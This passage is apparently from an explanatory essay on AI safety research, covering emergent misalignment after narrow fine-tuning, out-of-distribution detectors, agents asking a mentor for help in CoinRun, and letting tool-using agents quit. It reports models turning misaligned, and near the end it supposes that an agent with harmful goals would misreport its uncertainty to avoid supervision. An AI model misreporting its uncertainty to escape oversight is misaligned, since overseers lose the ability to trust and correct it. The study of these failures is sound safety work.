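The last factor, the inner product of the two lists, measures how much the two inputs rely on the same weights and plays the role of a kernel. With a Gaussian kernel and a length scale of 0.5, the effect on an input 2 units away would be only 0.03 percent as large as the effect on the example itself. In a network, the inner product need not shrink with distance in this way, because two inputs on unrelated subjects can rely on many of the same weights.

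The clearest case is *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a language model (training it further after it is finished) on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

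The 2025 paper repeated the experiment with code and with eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any one subject caused significant misalignment. Subtly wrong answers, which a human reviewer is more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

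*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on insecure code with control copies fine-tuned on secure code by the same method. It covers four models, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen family. Every version answered eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and GPT-4o rated the answers. Alignment fell in all four models after training on insecure code.

One explanation is that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that bad examples strengthen the villainous ones. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, identified patterns of internal activity linked to deception, sarcasm and manipulation in four models. Strengthening a single pattern made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, without fine-tuning. Adjusting single patterns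 in misaligned models brought them almost back to normal. Training on bad car advice could therefore change a model's answers to seemingly unrelated questions about politics, because the model can use the same pattern for both.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found further signs of this overlap. Fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions for the training prompts and for unrelated test questions. The resulting misalignment was broad but uneven, and the model's activity before fine-tuning could predict which questions would get worse answers. A designer might therefore be able to anticipate some of the damage, but a prediction of average scores is much weaker than a limit on the worst case.

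The effect also depends on how narrow the training data are. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the fine-tuning data was ordinary conversations and half was bad advice on finance, extreme sports or medicine. Only one of the six resulting models was significantly misaligned, in 18 percent of its answers (±8 points). *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an argument by Minder and colleagues that training on narrow data alone is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, and that experimenters should mix in harmless data. This is a fair objection to treating the most dramatic results as typical, but mixing didn't prevent misalignment in one of the six models, so it doesn't reliably remove the effect. *Innocuous-Seeming Data* also describes unexpected changes in a model's apparent identity after training on data as harmless as outdated bird names.

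### Keeping lessons outside the weights

After any update to the weights, earlier tests are evidence about the agent's present behaviour only if something limits how much that behaviour can have changed. A second kind of Lipschitz bound could provide this limit. If the network's outputs change by at most M per unit of change in its weights, an update of size u changes every output by at most M · u. Newhouse and colleagues note that this bound is closely related to the usual one for inputs, so it is probably similarly hard to keep small in a large, accurate network.

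A designer can also freeze the weights while the agent is in use, but the agent then stops learning from its mentor's answers. A compromise, based on the mentor-based algorithm, is to store the answers in a separate memory and keep training the network, provided that every proposal still has to pass the familiarity test. If an update ruins the network's behaviour, the network makes more wrong proposals, but the test turns some of them into queries and each of the others does little damage.

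This works only if the update leaves the distances unchanged. Suppose the agent takes its embedding from the same network, and training moves two very different situations close together. The agent can then mistake a dangerous proposal for a familiar one because of an old answer, even though its memory is intact. The designer therefore has to measure distances with a fixed copy of the network, or recheck the smoothness assumption after every update.

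## Can a neural network tell when a situation is unfamiliar?

The mentor-based algorithm is only as safe as its familiarity test. That test would need a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which Plaut and colleagues call a major open problem. Neural networks can approximate the distance between situations, but the approximation often misses the differences that matter. In the experiment closest to the theory, agents that used such an approximate detector did no better than agents that asked for help at random.

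### How accurate the test has to be

Suppose the detector misses a share m of the rounds in which the situation is unfamiliar and the learner's proposal is wrong. Any one of those rounds may be fatal, so the earlier damage bound grows by up to m · R, where R is the expected number of wrong proposals:

total expected damage ≤ L · ε · R + m · R

To keep the second term no larger than the first, m must be at most L · ε. In the two-dimensional example, this limit is 1 percent for a run of a million rounds and 0.01 percent for a run of a trillion.

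A designer can't confirm such a low miss rate during the run. To be 95 percent confident that m is below 1 percent, they would need to see about 300 wrong proposals without a miss, but a run of a million rounds has only about 30. For 10^12 rounds, they would need 30,000 wrong proposals and get about 300. They therefore have to test the detector on invented unfamiliar situations and hope that the real ones are no harder to spot.

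False alarms are less dangerous, but they also undermine the theorem's guarantee. A detector that flags 5 percent of familiar situations can add as many as 50,000 queries to a run of a million rounds. These extra queries grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, so the share of rounds with queries no longer tends to zero.

### Distances inside a network

A network's *features* are the numbers in one of its inner layers, usually the last one before the output. A simple detector stores the features of familiar inputs and measures how far a new input's features are from the nearest stored ones. This often works better than comparing raw images, because training tends to move the features of inputs with the same correct answer closer together.

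The same tendency causes the main failure, *feature collapse*, in which a new input gets almost the same features as familiar ones. Suppose a network learns to find fractures in X-rays of patients without metal implants. Its training doesn't reward it for representing implants, so it may give an X-ray with an implant almost the same features as one without. The distance between their features is then close to zero, and the detector treats the new X-ray as familiar.

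*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) proposes a method called SNGP to prevent this. It aims for features h(x) that satisfy a two-sided limit,

a · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ b · ‖x − x′‖

for some positive constants a and b. The right-hand side is the ordinary Lipschitz condition. The left-hand side prevents collapse, because inputs that are far apart must have features that are far apart. A function that satisfies both is *bi-Lipschitz*.

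SNGP tries to achieve this with *spectral normalization*, which shrinks a layer's weight matrix whenever it could stretch a vector by more than a chosen factor. Suppose each layer adds to its input a correction with a Lipschitz constant α below 1. For two inputs a distance d apart, the corrections differ by at most α · d, so the outputs are between (1 − α) · d and (1 + α) · d apart. After ten layers with α = 0.5, the distance can be anywhere from 0.001 · d to 58 · d, which is only a weak guarantee against collapse. With α = 0.1, the range is 0.35 · d to 2.6 · d, but such small corrections limit what each layer can learn.

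The 2020 paper left open whether methods like this bring networks closer to the bi-Lipschitz condition, and whether the condition explains their success. A follow-up, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), reported that the method worked well on many kinds of data. Good average results don't establish a value for *a*, which the familiarity test would need.

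A more basic problem is that the two-sided limit preserves distances between inputs, and those distances may not reflect the differences that matter. In a 64-by-64 grayscale image with brightness from 0 to 1, moving a small object might change 18 pixels from one extreme to the other, a distance of √18, or about 4.2. Making the whole image 0.1 darker gives a distance of 6.4. A detector that preserved these distances perfectly would rate the darker image as more unfamiliar, even if only the moved object was dangerous.

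### Returning to a cautious default

SNGP also replaces the network's last layer with one that approximates a Gaussian process. An ordinary last layer becomes more confident as an input gets further from the boundary between two answers, even if the input also gets further from all the training data. Suppose the training inputs lie between −1 and 1, and for an input x the first answer's score exceeds the second's by 2x. The network gives the first answer a probability of 88 percent at x = 1 and almost 100 percent at x = 10, where it has no training data.

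The prediction of a Gaussian process instead returns to a default value far from the data, and the designer can choose a cautious default. Suppose the process estimates how much better it is to act than to ask, with a default of −1, and the only data point shows an advantage of 1. With a Gaussian kernel and ℓ = 0.5, the estimate at distance r is

−1 + 2 · exp(−2r²)

This estimate is positive only up to a distance of about 0.59. An agent that acts only when the estimate is positive asks for help beyond that distance, without a separate detector. But r is a distance between features, so this method also fails under feature collapse.

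### Limits that apply to every detector

Even an ideal detector fails if familiar and unfamiliar inputs look alike. A detector flags some set of inputs, and the probability of that set can differ between the two kinds of input by at most their total variation distance D. Therefore

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − D

For example, suppose the detector sees a single number that is normally distributed for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, with means two standard deviations apart. D is then 0.68, so the two error rates add up to at least 32 percent. If the designer allows false alarms on only 1 percent of familiar inputs, even the best detector misses 63 percent of unfamiliar ones. The database command looks identical on a test copy and on the live system, so D is zero and no detector can do better than random guessing.

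Even if the two kinds of input don't overlap, the detector has to learn which inputs are familiar, usually from familiar examples alone. This is possible if the list of situations is finite. Suppose there are 1,000 familiar situations, all equally likely, and the detector accepts only situations it has already seen. It rejects every unfamiliar situation, and after 5,000 examples it wrongly rejects a familiar one less than 1 percent of the time.

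When situations vary continuously, none ever repeats exactly, so a detector that flags every situation it hasn't seen before would flag everything. To be useful, it has to accept new situations that are close to old ones. An adversary can then make one of those accepted situations dangerous, unless an assumption like local generalization rules this out. A detector can apply such an assumption but doesn't remove the need for one.

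### Asking for help in CoinRun

In his 2026 research agenda, Plaut argues that unfamiliar situations are inevitable and that some of them are ambiguous no matter how well an agent has learned. Suppose a robot has learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter, and then finds a vase in the way. Its training data don't show whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or irrelevant. Plaut concludes that agents should detect such situations and then ask for help or fall back on something safe.

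The earliest test of this idea on goal misgeneralization used CoinRun, the video game in which an agent learned to run to the right-hand wall instead of to the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a second agent, the mentor, on levels where the coin could be anywhere. The first agent then played 1,000 such levels with each method of deciding when to ask for help. Whenever it asked, the mentor chose its next action.

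Five of the methods used the agent's own confidence to decide when to ask. For example, the agent asked when the probability of its preferred action fell below a threshold. All five did better than never asking, and they did not differ significantly from each other. But the agent asked mostly after it had reached the right-hand wall, and rarely when it passed the coin.

The help rates also suggest that moving the coin barely changed the agent's confidence. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds using the training levels. A threshold that would have made the agent ask for help in 20 percent of rounds there also made it ask in about 20 percent of rounds on the new levels. If the moved coin had made the agent much less certain, it should have asked more often.

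They also tried *Deep SVDD*, a detector that trains a network to map familiar inputs into a small sphere and scores a new input by its distance from the centre. (The mentor theorem instead uses the distance to the nearest case with the same action.) The detector was barely better than the confidence methods when applied to the raw image, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels, but it did clearly better when applied to the agent's features.

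However, an agent that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability in every round, did as well as Deep SVDD and significantly better than the confidence methods. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests helped because many came early in the level, before the agent had made a mistake.

Two more policies were trained directly on the new levels to decide when to ask, as a test of how much better an agent could do. This would be unrealistic outside an experiment, since it requires access to the unfamiliar situations beforehand. Both policies did far better than every other method, and better than the mentor playing alone.

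| What the policy sees | Asks when the coin is visible | Asks when it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| The raw image | 11.4% of rounds | 0% |
| The first agent's features | 6.1% of rounds | 13.4% |

The policy that received the image learned to ask for help with the coin, while the one that received only the agent's features asked near ledges, where the coin often lay. Trinh and colleagues infer that the features don't represent the coin at all, because the agent never needed it to earn rewards in training. If they are right, this is a clear case of feature collapse, and no detector that relies on those features could register that the coin has moved, however well it measures distance.

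The coin task is also a weak test of whether a method prevents deaths. An agent scores 10 if it reaches the coin and 0 otherwise, whether it runs out of time or dies by hitting a monster, so a method can raise the average score without making deaths less frequent.

### Why random requests did so well

Plaut also reports newer, unpublished results from CoinRun. Once the agent asks for help, the mentor now stays in control until the end of the level, which is more realistic for high-stakes uses. The baseline agent decides at random at the start of each level whether to hand over control.

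Two simple methods did best. In one, the agent asked for help when its highest action probability was low. In the other, it asked with a fixed probability in every round, as the random agent of 2024 did. Deep SVDD and an *ensemble*, a group of networks, did not beat the baseline. Plaut and his collaborators suspect that a small object in a new place is a subtler change than detectors usually have to catch.

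An agent that decides at random in every round whether to ask for help, rather than once per level, is more likely to ask in longer levels. With a probability of 1 percent per round, it asks at least once in 39 percent of levels that last 50 rounds and in 95 percent of those that last 300. An agent that runs past the coin and gets stuck at the wall therefore almost always gets help eventually.

Plaut points out that this works only because going to the wall does no harm. If the wall were deadly, the agent would die before it could learn anything from the delay. He proposes this change, which would make the game a much better test of a catastrophe guarantee.

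### A benchmark with 19 tasks

CoinRun is a single game, so its results might not apply to others. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods on 19 tasks: three simple mazes, 11 video games and five robot-arm tasks. The agent first masters an easier or different version of each task alone, then attempts the new version with an expert it has not trained with. In every round, it can hand control to the expert or take it back.

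For each round under the expert's control, the agent loses a fraction α of the average reward per action. At α = 1, an agent that always gives the expert control earns about zero. The benchmark combines results for several values of α into one score, so a method can't win by always asking for help.

No method performed best in more than three of the 19 tasks, and asking at random performed best in several. Methods based on the agent's confidence significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten tasks. Danesh and colleagues therefore advise against assuming that a sophisticated detector is always better for safety.

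Danesh and colleagues also looked for the cause of the poor results. Every method has a setting, such as a threshold, that the designer must choose before seeing the new version of the task. They chose it using a rehearsal in which a deliberately undertrained agent stood in for the struggling learner and the fully trained agent stood in for the expert. Choosing the settings with full knowledge of the new task brought little improvement in most cases, but replacing the methods with a policy trained on the new task brought substantial gains in ten tasks. The poor results therefore came mainly from the form of the rule, since a single threshold on a single score is too crude to determine when help is worthwhile.

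In 15 of the 19 tasks, the policies trained on the new task did better when they could see the raw input as well as the agent's features and action probabilities. This suggests that the missing coin is not an isolated case.

The rehearsal requires a rough estimate of how badly the agent will do on the new task, which a designer who fears an unknown catastrophe doesn't have. The benchmark also leaves out tasks for which Danesh and colleagues couldn't create a matching undertrained agent. Its scores are averages over many attempts, and its experts are programs that always respond immediately.

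### Confidence in language models

Developers rarely publish the training data of language models, so outsiders can't measure how far a new prompt is from it. Plaut suggests using uncertainty as a proxy for that distance. He and two collaborators tested whether the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers help predict its errors. They gave 15 models multiple-choice questions from five datasets and used the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence.

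A model is *calibrated* if, for example, it is right 80 percent of the time when its confidence is 80 percent. Models without further training for conversation were well calibrated, but chat models were not, and more capable chat models were no better calibrated than the rest. Both kinds were more likely to be correct when their confidence was higher, and this relationship was stronger in more capable models.

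An agent can use a model's confidence to decide when to ask for help even if that confidence isn't calibrated. Suppose a chat model's confidence is 99 percent whenever its answer is right and 97 percent whenever its answer is wrong. An agent that asks for help whenever confidence is below 98 percent never makes a mistake. However, the designer can find that threshold only by checking the model's answers to similar questions, and the threshold may be wrong for unfamiliar ones.

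A network can also be confident in an unfamiliar situation. The CoinRun agent could be sure of its next step because it had learned the wrong goal thoroughly. Similarly, a language model may be confident about a command it has seen thousands of times, even in a setting where that command is disastrous.

### Letting an agent quit

Language models increasingly use tools such as web browsers, where an error can do more damage than a wrong multiple-choice answer. In another project that Plaut describes, he and his collaborators let such agents quit a task, which amounts to abstaining. They ran 12 models on the 144 tasks in the ToolEmu test suite, and another language model rated each run from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

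They compared the standard instructions with two expanded versions. The first added only that the agent could quit at any time. The second added that it must quit in certain cases, such as when it couldn't rule out harmful consequences or needed more information to act safely.

| Added instruction | Average change in safety | Average change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| May quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
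| Must quit if unsure about safety | +0.40 | −0.03 |

Safety improved most in the proprietary models, by 0.64 on average, though some of these also became noticeably less helpful. These are large gains for a few added sentences, which any user can write. But Plaut notes that the experiment can't separate the effect of quitting from the effect of reminding the agent to be careful, since no group received only a reminder. He and his collaborators plan to add such a group.

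An average is also a poor measure of the worst cases. Safety could rise by 0.40 because many slightly careless runs became careful, while the few disastrous ones stayed the same. Quitting can itself cause harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving files between servers may leave both copies incomplete, so it has to recognize the risk before it starts.

All these methods assume that the agent asks or quits when it detects a risk. Plaut concedes that an agent with harmful goals would probably misreport its uncertainty to avoid supervision. He intends his approach as part of training, rather than as a way to catch such an agent after release. During training, an agent that is uncertain about its true objective has a reason to ask, because the answer helps it learn that objective.
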